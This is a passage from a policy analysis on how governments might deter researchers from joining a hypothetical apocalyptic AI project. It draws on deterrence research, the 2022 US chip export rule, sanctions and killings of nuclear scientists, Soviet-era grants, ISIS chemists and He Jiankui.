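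The chances of being charged and convicted still matter to a specialist whose work breaks no clear law. Suppose the police have a 50% chance of finding a project, prosecutors charge 90% of its staff, and courts convict 80% of those charged. The chance of punishment is then 36%, so the uncommitted specialist in the earlier example, who joins when it is below 20%, would stay out. If the law is so vague that prosecutors can charge only 10% of the staff, the chance falls to 4% and he would join.

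Nagin finds five studies of imprisonment convincing and discusses them alongside a larger body of work on policing. The first four results below come from those five studies, and the last two concern the police.

| Change in the threat | Mainly affects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Courts threaten people who owe fines with a short spell in jail | Certainty | A substantial rise in payment |
| California threatens 25 years or more for a third serious offence | Severity | Arrests about 20% lower among people with two |
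| Richmond, Virginia, sends gun offenders to federal courts with longer sentences | Severity | No apparent effect |
| Young offenders in Florida turn 18 and face adult courts | Both | A very small fall, which could be chance |
| Police double their patrols at the places with most crime | Certainty | Calls about crime fall by 6 to 13% |
| Washington, D.C., increases its police presence by about half during terrorism alerts | Certainty | A significant fall in crime |

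These percentages do not clearly show that certainty deters more than severity. The California law had a larger effect than the doubled patrols, and the Florida result is evidence against a deterrent effect of either, because punishment becomes both more certain and more severe when an offender becomes an adult. In the fifth study of imprisonment, young men noticed the change, raising their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they behaved differently.

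Nagin has two other reasons for preferring certain punishment to long sentences. Studies consistently find that more police means less crime, whereas studies of longer sentences often find no effect. Adding months to a short sentence also seems to deter people, while adding years to a long one hardly does. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, the economists who measured the 20% drop in California, calculated that the prison terms there probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. Cost is a weaker objection for an apocalyptic AI project. Keeping ten engineers in prison for decades would be cheap if it helped prevent human extinction, so a government might accept a penalty with only a small effect.

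The agreement among experts is also less independent than it looks. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than punishment, summarizes an earlier review by Nagin. Nagin also co-wrote the paper with Durlauf that finds very substantial evidence that certainty deters crime and little evidence that severity does.

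These findings apply to a specialist to the extent that his work resembles the crimes studied. Nagin thinks that police deter people mainly by being present where a crime would otherwise happen, and he found little sign that better detective work raises the risk of capture. When the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. Training an AI model is more like fraud than robbery, because nobody can see it from the street. The nearest equivalent to a patrol would be an inspector in the data centre or an auditor who reads the training records.

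The studies also covered ordinary offenders, who had not been told that their crimes would save the world. Asahara told his scientists this, and they seem to have ignored the risk of arrest when it was low. The findings therefore apply much more to a contractor who wants a salary than to a convert.

Arrest alone might frighten a contracted researcher more than it would frighten a thief. One explanation for why a high chance of being caught deters people is that a person who is arrested loses the respect of friends and family and his standing at work, whatever the court later decides. A researcher with a good reputation and a well-paid profession has more to lose.

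In Operation Ceasefire in the 1990s, Boston police called gang members to meetings and warned them that if anyone in a gang committed serious violence, all its members would face every available charge, including for unrelated drug dealing. A government could similarly warn a project's staff in person. Other cities copied the method, but in High Point, North Carolina, early reports showed very large effects and later estimates were much more modest.

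### The American chip rule of 2022

In October 2022 the American government made an unusually certain threat to a large group of engineers. It barred "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and anyone living in the United States, from helping to develop or make advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence. Fortune China (2022) reported that earlier export controls on China had applied only to companies and organisations, not people. The rule affected hundreds of executives and professionals, many of them born in China. Cao reports in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several had worked in the American chip industry and become citizens before returning.

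People began leaving almost as soon as the rule took effect on 12 October. Semiconductor Digest soon reported a wave of resignations, some by senior managers, at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), ChangXin Memory Technologies and two other Chinese firms. YMTC asked its American staff to resign. Its long-serving chief executive, Simon Yang, a US passport holder, had stepped down just before the rule was announced, and two people told reporters he left because of pressure from Washington, according to Fudzilla. Naura, a Beijing chip equipment maker, suspended its American employees, Mezha reports.

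All this happened within weeks, long before any court could have heard a case. The certainty of punishment was high because the engineers worked openly for registered companies that knew which passports they held. Employers also did much of the enforcing, and some asked engineers to resign, so an unknown share of the departures were not the engineers' own choice. But the companies were themselves responding to a threat, and both they and their staff behaved as the model predicts for people who value their careers.

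Some Americans stayed. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* describes exemptions for part of the workforce and mentions reports that others would have to give up their citizenship to remain. The chairman of AMEC, a leading Chinese equipment maker, was an American citizen, and so were at least four executives at the chip firm Piotech, according to Pandaily. A month after the rule, RSIS (2022), a Singaporean research school, could not yet tell whether the founders of AMEC and another company, ACM Research, would stay or leave. A founder has far more to lose by leaving than an engineer with offers from several American companies, so a penalty that makes an engineer leave may not be enough to make a founder leave.

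Any threat that depends on nationality has a weakness, because people can renounce their citizenship. An engineer could escape this one that way, and it never applied to his Chinese colleagues. Asia Times noted that China was still determined to make its most advanced chips, and for that it could call on engineers whom American law did not reach.

A similar ban on working for an apocalyptic AI project might be very effective against employees if the government could identify the project. The chip rule covered a type of factory, and the locations of those factories were well known. The government would not know to name a project with a false stated purpose and an innocent name. It could instead ban a type of work, but a broader ban would frighten more innocent people.

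The China Initiative, a US programme of prosecutions aimed at Chinese espionage, probably deterred some scientists from lawful work. Under the programme, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Fortune China reports that Chen thought the programme had caused needless fear among academics, and that the government ended it in February 2022 because it unfairly targeted people of Chinese descent.

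### Designations and prosecutions

In a designation, a government or the United Nations lists a named person for an asset freeze, a travel ban or a ban on dealings. This requires less proof than a criminal trial and can be used against someone whose own government will never arrest him.

The threat of punishment clearly failed to deter Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, an Iranian nuclear physicist. The UN listed him for sanctions in 2007, and a bomb in Tehran wounded him in November 2010. The next year Iran put him in charge of its Atomic Energy Organization, and in 2012 the United States imposed its own sanctions because of that job. He later sat in parliament, ran for president and said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* reports that he had joined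 the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's Islamic system, after the 1979 revolution. He believed in the state, which also paid and promoted him, so losing access to American banks did him little harm.

Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a theoretical physicist, supervised part of Iran's nuclear weapons programme in the early 2000s. The United States sanctioned him in 2019, when he was president of Islamic Azad University, and he kept the post until his death. His career depended on the Iranian government, not American universities. Sanctions would have more effect on a specialist who hoped to work abroad.

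Publishing names can also endanger the people listed. In 2011 Abbasi-Davani told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that sanctions documents had included the names and addresses of three colleagues whom assassins had since killed. Tobey (2020), a former American nonproliferation official, rejects his suggestion that the agency was involved. But a list drawn up to freeze bank accounts could still help someone who wanted to harm the people on it, and a government that listed AI researchers would have to consider this risk.

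The Pakistani nuclear engineer Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood is closer to the kind of person an apocalyptic project would recruit. After he retired, he set up a charity that worked in Afghanistan under the Taliban, and in August 2001 he met Osama bin Laden there. Pakistan detained him that autumn, and in December the United States and the UN listed him and his charity. He never stood trial. He was deeply religious and no longer had an employer who could dismiss him, so ordinary career threats would have had little effect on him. The detention and listing came after the meeting and may have prevented another, but if so, it was because the Pakistani authorities stopped him and not because he changed his mind.

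Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, ran a network made up mostly of people who were in it for the money. European and South African engineers and businessmen helped him supply enrichment technology to other countries, including Libya and Iran. In theory, the threat of punishment should work especially well on such people, but the law had treated these offences lightly. Dutch courts convicted Henk Slebos, one of Khan's suppliers, of illegal exports to Pakistan in 1985 and again, over later shipments, in 2005. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa, pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended prison sentence. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him within days, though he then spent five years under house arrest.

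Exposure broke up the network before most of the trials began, so the prosecutions could not have deterred its members from joining. The prosecutions might have warned others, but a suspended sentence after many years of profitable trade is a weak warning. The case supports Nagin in one respect, because these men ran a business across several countries for years and the risk of capture seemed low enough to accept.

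### Violence against scientists

States have also tried to frighten scientists by attacking them. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, Jordan and Whitlark count nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep weapons of mass destruction from an adversary. At least four countries did this to scientists in nine national programmes. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that such attacks may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and can make a government want the weapon more.

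In the early 1960s, Egypt employed German engineers to build rockets. In 1962 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, killed Heinz Krug, whose German company bought supplies for the programme, and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on the wartime V-2 rocket. According to Tobey, Israel reportedly also sent warnings to the others. Most of the Germans had left Egypt by the later 1960s, but West Germany had drawn some of them home with offers of work, so fear cannot fully explain their departure. Israel allegedly also tried to intimidate Europeans who worked for Iraq. According to Jordan and Whitlark, in 1980 it bombed the home of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, and the offices of his firm as a warning.

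Iran is the largest case, and its scientists mostly worked for their own country. Jordan and Whitlark count ten scientists whom attackers killed between 2007 and June 2025, while the Institute for Science and International Security counts six. Israel killed many at once in the war of June 2025 and publicly acknowledged it. The institute identified 19 dead by name, though one was another victim's wife and one, an AI expert, may have died because of an explosion in the building next door. *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025) puts the total above 30. The eleven on Israel's own list had an average age of 60, and nine of them had worked on the weapons programme that Iran formally closed around 2003.

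CSIS, a research institute in Washington, finds that Iran had always managed to rebuild its programme and recruit new scientists after earlier killings. After the 2025 war an Iranian official claimed that hundreds of others could replace the dead, and NDTV's *Dead Men Walking* reports that each key figure had a deputy in case of attack. Iranian officials would say such things whether or not they were true. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five scientists, admitted that filling the gap would take time.

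The Institute for Science and International Security thinks that 2025 may be different. Israel killed people and also destroyed documents and workshops, and much of the most secret knowledge may have existed only in a few people's heads. Israel also used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards and safety to anyone who informed on secret work. A young physicist whom Iran asked to join would have to fear that Israel would kill him or that a colleague would inform on him.

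So far there is hardly any direct evidence that this has persuaded scientists to leave. The most promising sign is a Jerusalem Post report that at least 15 of about 100 survivors on an Israeli list were considering new careers, but the Post may have misread the article it cited, by Swan and Nuki. Iran International took the figure to be the number of names from the list that Swan and Nuki's newspaper had seen, and NDTV took it to be the number of researchers Iran had moved.

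Iran's treatment of the survivors is better documented. It moved most of them into safe houses in Tehran and the north of the country, and gave their university teaching to people with no connection to the nuclear programme. This cut them off from ordinary life and made them depend on the state for housing, income and protection. The bombs were supposed to make leaving the programme more attractive, but a scientist who lives with his family in a guarded villa, and whose old post belongs to someone else, has fewer ways to leave. An apocalyptic leader could likewise use an attack on his staff to make them more dependent on him.

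The scientists also had reasons to fear their own government, which had intimidated and imprisoned some of them over about four decades, according to CISAC's *Hecker & Milani*, a summary of an article by two Stanford scholars. Ardeshir Hosseinpour died of gas poisoning in 2007, and some reports blamed the Mossad. His sister later claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had killed him for refusing to work on the nuclear programme, according to The National Interest's *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists*. Her claim is unproven. If some scientists did face death for refusing, a foreign threat would only have given them a choice between two dangers, and those who stayed may not have believed in the programme.

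Evidence for a backlash is also mixed. *National Elites Day* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, honours scientists killed in the 2025 war and in a second war in 2026 as martyrs. Jordan and Whitlark had warned that treating dead scientists as martyrs could strengthen support for a government. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in nuclear weapons than his father was, according to *Američke obavještajne službe tvrde*, a report in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz. But most of their information about his views dates from before the 2026 war, so that war can't have caused those views. American officials say that Iran has not rebuilt its programme, but the United States bombed the main enrichment sites in 2025, so nobody can tell how much of that is due to the loss of scientists.

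Tobey expects that killing scientists would at most delay a nuclear programme, because hundreds of key people work on it. He doubts that losing several scientists would stop a country that has enough of them to build a bomb. A small AI project might be more vulnerable to such losses. But if the authorities could find its three or four indispensable people, they could usually arrest them. A government would seriously consider killing them mainly if another state were protecting the project, and that state could also supply replacements.

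Finding the right people is also difficult. In 1944 the American intelligence officer Moe Berg attended a lecture by Werner Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket. Berg had to judge for himself whether Heisenberg was close to building a bomb for Hitler, and he concluded that Heisenberg was not. Several Manhattan Project scientists knew Heisenberg personally, yet they had tended to overestimate his part in the German effort. A stranger judging an AI engineer from his publications would know much less. Tobey adds that as a project matures, it may come to depend more on its engineers and technicians than on its famous scientists.

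Killing scientists also raises legal and moral objections. Scientists do not pose an immediate threat of violence, they presumably obey the laws of their own country, and unless it is at war they are not obviously legitimate targets. Tobey thinks the world would be more dangerous and less just if every country felt entitled to kill people who improved another's weapons. A piece in *Physics World* called for all scientists to be protected as civilians, whatever their expertise. The June 2025 attacks also killed many of the scientists' relatives. In PBS's *Strike on Iran*, people who had lived in Tehranchi's building said they knew him as a physicist and university head and did not know he was important to the government.

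Tobey nevertheless predicts that a state that fears annihilation will set such scruples aside. He quotes the historian Thomas Powers, who wrote of the Heisenberg plot that strange things can seem reasonable to those who "know only enough to fear the worst". Tobey's prediction is uncomfortable when applied to AI, because people could use the fear of extinction to justify almost anything, including attacks on researchers who have merely said they would welcome a successor to humanity.

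### People who never joined

Successful deterrence is as hard to detect in these cases as Wilner found it in counterterrorism. No one counts a physicist who chose astronomy over nuclear work after the 2010 bombings, or a chip engineer who turned down a job in Wuhan. Abbasi-Davani is well known because he carried on. Nagin describes the same problem in policing, where an officer whose presence prevents a burglary makes no arrest, so arrest statistics miss much of the deterrence. Successful threats against scientists are even harder to detect, since nobody knows how many people a secret programme approached.

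Departures can overstate the effect of a threat, because people who resign under one may have wanted to leave anyway. Simon Yang left YMTC before the chip rule existed, perhaps for several reasons. The rule offers the best evidence partly because it affected people in publicly visible jobs, whose resignations made the news. It shows how employees respond when punishment is nearly certain, but not how a recruit responds to a threat he has only heard about.

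In a talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark, who had by then found 48 killings of scientists, asked why states have killed scientists so rarely if it works. States might doubt that it works, but they might also have moral scruples, fear retaliation or lack good intelligence.

### Paying informants from fines

If certainty of punishment is what counts, a government could try to raise it by paying people to report illegal AI work. *The Goal*, a page on Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea, describes a scheme called a fine-insured bounty. The law would ban the development of unsafe AI and set enormous fines for it. The first person to expose a violation would receive the fine. Developers would have to carry insurance against these fines, so insurers would audit them and raise premiums for those who took risks. The scheme's stated purpose is to make dangerous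 researchers switch jobs.

The Extinction Bounties website is concerned with deliberate enemies of humanity as well as careless companies. Its *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development* takes for granted that many people sincerely believe replacing humans with AI is a moral duty. It relies on the fact that a project needs equipment and colleagues, both of which leave traces, and does not try to change these people's minds.

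A bounty could have a large effect on a small project. If it raised each member's chance of reporting the project from the 2% in the earlier example to 10%, a team of three would have a 27% chance of exposure instead of 6%, and the uncommitted specialist would refuse to join. A leader might respond by replacing colleagues with AI agents, which a bounty would not motivate to report the project, but the provider of a commercial model would still see the agents' requests and could claim the money.

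Bounties would work best inside registered companies. A secret project would not buy insurance, so a fine could take no more than its members owned. A reward that depended on the fine might then be small, unless the leader was rich or the state added money. A researcher with a house and some savings loses the same amount whether the fine is ten million dollars or ten billion, even if, as the website suggests, a fine equal to all the money in the world might be lenient for risking humanity's end. Once a fine exceeds what a person owns, raising it makes the punishment no more severe, and only the chance of having to pay can still be increased.

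The scheme would also need a clear definition of the offence. Extinction Bounties suggests that the details can, and probably should, stay "a little fuzzy", with existing models allowed and the training of more powerful ones probably not. That vagueness would weaken the deterrent, because a specialist who cannot tell whether his work is legal may assume that it is, and one who avoids anything doubtful may still be reported by a colleague hoping for the bounty. The reward would also encourage false reports, so courts would have to test each claim carefully, and slow, uncertain trials would reduce the certainty of punishment that the bounty was meant to create.

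Most people with good evidence would be insiders who had broken the law themselves, so a bounty for evidence would have to come with an amnesty and protection from the group. The money would make it even more tempting to join a project in order to inform on it. But a bounty could influence people whom the threat of punishment no longer deters, such as Okazaki, who demanded money from Asahara for his silence and might have sold his testimony instead.

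## Do careers, reputation and better offers work better than penalties?

Fines and ruined careers are weak threats against people with little to lose, and some of the scientists who most worry governments have had very little. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons lost their jobs or much of their pay. They broke no Western law by looking for a new employer. Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them, so they paid for civilian research to encourage them to stay at home.

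### Grants for Soviet scientists

The best-known channel was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which a group of governments founded in 1992 to pay weapons scientists for peaceful work. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that its projects were meaningful and eased the demoralisation that might lead a scientist to work for an unfriendly government. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) credited the centre with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home. But the number who stayed is not a measure of how many would have left without the centre.

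For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a state such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Half of the sample had received a Western grant. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Ball, 12% of grant recipients would consider such a move, compared with 25% of scientists who had applied unsuccessfully or never applied. These figures average 18.5%, slightly below the 21% Ball gave for the whole sample, so they are probably based on different counts. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference between grant recipients and the other scientists.

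The survey has other weaknesses. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample left out many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The US State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants. Some respondents who said they would consider a job in Iran might never have taken one, while anyone already negotiating with Iran would have had good reason to deny any interest.

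The comparison is also open to doubt, since scientists who win Western grants may already have been friendlier to the West. Consistent with this, Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that grants from Russian sources did not make scientists less willing to go. If money alone kept scientists from going, Russian grants should have helped too, unless they were too small. The Western grants may have worked by giving scientists foreign colleagues and a reputation they wanted to keep, or they may have had no effect and gone to people who would have stayed anyway.

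*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) separates the effect of a grant from the qualities of the scientists who receive it. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to Soviet scientists who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Scientists with three papers were probably much like those with two, so the grant is the most likely cause of any later difference between their careers. Ganguli found that it more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and kept more of them in science, especially outside Moscow, where other opportunities were scarcer. The published version (Ganguli 2017) also reports that the effects lasted.

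The $500 grants reduced emigration only in Moscow. A second grant of $1,000, which the best scientists had to share with their teams, seems to have made leaving easier, probably because it kept them productive enough for foreign institutions to want them. These were basic researchers, and many who left went to the United States, Israel or Europe. The study is strong evidence that a small, certain payment can change a scientist's career, but it provides little evidence about moves to North Korea.

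Probably few of the scientists who told Ball and Gerber that they would consider such a move ever had the chance. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, did try to sell his skills. He was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The next year he approached the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic, and reportedly got no response. Western money may have mattered less than the lack of buyers, although nobody knows how many of his former colleagues moved to countries of concern.

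### What the money bought

A government that offers people money for not doing something has to decide whom to pay. The US Energy Department ran its own scheme from 1994, and paid scientists partly through the Moscow centre and its Ukrainian counterpart. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, reviewed the scheme in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). In the 97 projects for which the GAO had complete payment records, 54% of the 6,453 participants had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The GAO also found that 15% of the participants were born in 1970 or later and so were unlikely to have worked on Soviet weapons, though the two groups may overlap.

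The department had also exaggerated the number of jobs it had created. It counted 350 jobs at one institute, but the institute's officials said 160 people had worked there, most part-time. Scientists regularly waited between three months and a year for their pay. A scientist choosing between an American project and an Iranian job might not have been able to wait that long.

Even so, the scheme was cheap. The 6,453 participants received $25.1 million, or about $3,900 each. If payments like these made 13 in every 100 recipients unwilling to work for a dangerous state, as Ball and Gerber's figures suggest, then counting only those who claimed weapons experience, the scheme would have changed the minds of about 390 people, at about $65,000 each. This estimate leaves out the department's own costs and assumes that the survey measured a real effect. But even ten times that figure might seem small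 compared with the harm one expert could do.

A more serious problem is that payments can preserve the skill they are meant to neutralise. Officials at ten institutes told GAO that the American money helped them to recruit and keep younger scientists. A former weapons scientist who becomes a trader gradually loses his practical skill, but one on a research grant may keep it and teach it to others. Some American laboratory officials thought the younger scientists should receive money too, because one generation can pass its expertise to the next. A government trying to keep engineers from joining an apocalyptic AI project would face the same problem, since paying them to stay in AI would leave them available for hire later.

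Offers also depend on the government of the country where the scientists live. Nearly twenty years after the Moscow centre opened, Russia was preparing to withdraw from it, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. A senior Russian atomic official had already told GAO that Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk.

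Younger scientists may be the most responsive to a good offer, whoever makes it. In Ball and Gerber's survey, older scientists were less likely to say they would consider working in a rogue state. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a second paper from the same survey, found that attitudes to social responsibility also differed mainly by age, with younger scientists more inclined to put the individual first. The younger scientists started their careers as Soviet science fell apart, so both results may say more about that generation than about youth.

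### Two men who worked for the Islamic State

By his own account, Suleiman al-Afari had no rival offer when he went to work on chemical weapons for the Islamic State. He was a geologist at Iraq's Ministry of Industry and Minerals when the group captured Mosul in 2014, according to The Daily Beast's *Scientist Claims He Made Chemical Weapons for ISIS*. *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm over Islamic State chemical weapons* (Field, 2019) summarises what he later told The Washington Post in prison. When his government salary stopped arriving, he started going to his office because government jobs "are hard to get". The new administrators eventually visited and assigned him to help set up their chemical weapons programme. He saw the Islamic State as the new government and therefore his employer, and he stayed in the job for 15 months.

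Two Iraqi intelligence officers had described al-Afari very differently in March 2016, telling the Associated Press anonymously that he had specialised in chemical and biological weapons under Saddam Hussein and now ran the Islamic State's chemical research branch (Abdul-Zahra, *Iraqi officials*). NPR's *U.S. Hopes ISIS Prisoner Will Lead Americans to Chemical Weapons* (2016) adds that he had long been a member of the group, but it takes this from officials who spoke to the Associated Press, so it does not independently confirm the story.

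Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Al-Afari was on death row, so he had reason to present himself as a clerk who needed his wages rather than a believer. The officials were describing the first known success of a new American policy of capturing the group's leaders, and a senior weapons expert would seem a more important capture than a geologist. If he had been a member for years, his missing salary probably explains little about why he worked for the group.

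There is better evidence that the Islamic State as a whole relied on wages. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that UN investigators studied the group's payroll records and found that it had assigned hundreds of people to chemical weapons and advertised for scientists and technical experts, some of them abroad. It attracted people from countries including the United States, France and Belgium. They presumably had other choices, which suggests that pay was not the only attraction.

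Making al-Afari a better offer in occupied Mosul would have been difficult. The Iraqi government could have kept paying him to stay at home, but the Islamic State could have taxed his salary or ordered him to work regardless. He did face a penalty when American forces captured him in February 2016. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* cites later reports that an Iraqi doctor had replaced him.

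"Ahmed", a chemist with a doctorate, would have been easier to win over. Researchers interviewed him in a Baghdad prison for The Daily Beast's *ISIS Chemical-Weapons Expert Speaks*. He said sectarian discrimination after 2003 had kept him, a Sunni, out of government science, and that he had looked for work in Qatar, Bahrain and Abu Dhabi without success. While he was studying in India, a scientist friend in the Islamic State encouraged him to help the group. Ahmed wanted a well-equipped laboratory and recognition, and said he was not very religious. He sent the group research over the internet and intended to join its laboratory in Mosul after he graduated.

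He told his interviewers that he stopped when he looked more closely at the group's violent ideology. They found him boastful, and he was still trying to get a job out of them, so his story may not be reliable. But he offered his skills to the Islamic State, the Kurdish forces and the Americans in turn, so he does not seem very attached to any cause. A research post in Baghdad or Doha would probably have kept him away more cheaply than any threat, if someone had known to offer it.

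The cases of Ahmed and of Tsuchiya, Aum Shinrikyo's chemist, also show that a prisoner's account of his motives is hard to rely on. Tsuchiya played down the attraction of a laboratory and emphasised religion, whereas Ahmed did the reverse. Either may have been telling the truth, but each gave the explanation that did him least harm with his audience.

### He Jiankui's disgrace

Ahmed wanted recognition, which scientists can also withhold from one another. The best-known recent case is He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist who announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had prepared publicity videos and seems to have expected acclaim, but more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work. His university in Shenzhen dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million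 yuan, or about $430,000.

The disgrace came too late to prevent the births, and it did not end his career. He left prison in 2022 and within months announced a new laboratory in Beijing to develop a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. Losing his university post was a serious but temporary setback, because he could still find people willing to fund or employ him.

His return does not necessarily mean that deterrence failed. Chinese authorities had barred him for life from assisted reproduction, the field in which he had done the harm, but not from all research. A scientist who can still do respectable work has something to lose if he offends again. If every laboratory had shut him out, the only people left to employ him might have been those who wanted someone willing to do what he had done.

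It is harder to say whether the case deterred anyone else. In 2019, months after He Jiankui's dismissal, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to edit embryos too. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. He Jiankui's ruined reputation evidently did not keep Rebrikov quiet, although Rebrikov said he would seek official approval, which He Jiankui had not obtained.

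He Jiankui led his project and set its aims, but the court also convicted two colleagues. Zhang Renli received two years in prison and Qin Jinzhou a suspended sentence. Their position resembled that of the specialists an AI project would need. They could not expect as much fame as He if the experiment succeeded, but they shared the disgrace when it failed. A threat to their reputations, made early enough, might have deterred them even if it would not have deterred him.

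### Researchers with many offers

The leading AI researchers of 2025 were in nearly the opposite position to the Soviet scientists of 1992. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This may have been exaggerated, since Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta that month, denied having received one. Meta also reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over several years, though Meta disputed the figure. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta that October.

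These extreme cases concern a few people at the very top of the profession. But they suggest that recruiting such people would cost an apocalyptic leader a great deal, and that money might not be enough. A researcher who refuses a fortune from Meta because he prefers his colleagues would presumably need more than a salary to join a project run by a stranger.

A good outside offer also weakens the threat of dismissal. Suppose a researcher's present job is worth 60 to him, on the scale of the earlier examples, and his next-best offer is worth 55. He would lose only 5 if his employer dismissed him. If the chance of dismissal were 0.3, his expected loss would be 1.5, which would deter hardly anyone. But if every AI company refused to hire him and his best remaining job were worth 20, he would lose 40, and his expected loss would be 12. Career threats therefore deter sought-after people much more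 when the whole industry makes them than when one employer does.

A better offer usually deters a specialist more than a threat of the same size, because he discounts a penalty by the chance of being caught but can rely on an offer he already holds. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a penalty of 50 units does no more to keep him out than a pay rise of 5 units from another employer. However, an offer costs money every time someone accepts it, while a threat that works costs almost nothing because it rarely has to be carried out. In AI, companies already make these offers for their own reasons, so governments benefit without paying for them.

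Good job prospects can also make penalties more effective. The American engineers who left Chinese chip firms in 2022 could do so partly because other companies wanted them, so obeying the law was easier for them than it would have been for someone with no other offers. Congress combined a penalty with American funding when it barred the Energy Department from paying any scientist who, in the department's judgment, had discussed weapons of mass destruction with a country of concern. A scientist with an American grant could then lose it by discussing such weapons with Iran.

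Most engineers do not receive offers like Tulloch's. A project that only adapts an open-weight model might need between two and ten competent people, and it could look for them among those the industry has passed over, such as graduates who cannot get a visa or researchers who have been fired. Their position is more like Ahmed's than Tulloch's. If AI systems take over much of the routine research, more people with valuable skills may find themselves in this position, with fewer employers to choose from. Ganguli's results suggest that modest grants would have the most effect on these people, but GAO's audit indicates that a government would struggle to tell them apart from other applicants.

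### Making AI research shameful

Some people hope that public disapproval could deter researchers where courts and pay cannot. One proposal is to stigmatise AI research so strongly on moral grounds that people would see the career as they see arms dealing or worse. Friends would avoid researchers, parents would be ashamed of them and landlords would refuse to rent to them. Investors, lawyers and banks would keep away for fear of being stigmatised too. AI researchers are used to admiration, so they would have few defences, unlike researchers in fields that have been controversial for decades, and most could move to cybersecurity or computer games. Disapproval might also prepare the way for law, as horror at poison gas in the First World War did for the ban on chemical weapons.

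This would probably shrink the number of people working in AI, if it caught on. But its effect on recruitment to an apocalyptic project depends on who feels the stigma most. With a 0.25 chance of punishment, the specialist from the earlier example values joining the project at 17.5 and an ordinary AI job at 20. Suppose his best job outside AI is worth 12 to him, and stigma would subtract 10 from the value of any option where he felt it in full.

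| Where the stigma falls | Joining the project | Best alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17.5 | 20 (AI job) | Stays out |
| On all AI work equally | 7.5 | 12 (other job) | Stays out |
| On all AI work, but project members feel only a fifth of it | 15.5 | 12 (other job) | Joins |
| Only on the project | 7.5 | 20 (AI job) | Stays out |

The third case is the worrying one, because general stigma could push someone into the project who would otherwise have stayed out. A researcher surrounded by people who admire his work may hardly notice public opinion, while one at an ordinary company has neighbours and family who notice it. Stigma would then make the ordinary job worse and leave the project almost as attractive as before.

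Stigma may also hurt people who agree with those imposing it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many Western institutions cut ties with Russian science. An anonymous online survey drew responses from more than 400 Russian scientists, two of whom supported the war, according to Science|Business' *Anti-war Russian scientists ambivalent over scientific sanctions against them*. The survey was not presented as representative, and opponents of the war may have been more willing to answer. But most respondents had signed a petition against the war, and isolation affected them as much as it affected supporters. The researcher who ran the survey had read that even liberal Serbian scientists came to resent the West after it isolated them in the 1990s.

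Stigma may drive out of AI companies the people a government would most like to keep there. An engineer who worries about extinction might leave a stigmatised company, while one who thinks the public is sentimental about its own species would stay. The companies would then have a larger share of people who do not care what others think, with more reason to stick together. Asahara used outside criticism to unite his followers, treating complaints from families and journalists as persecution.

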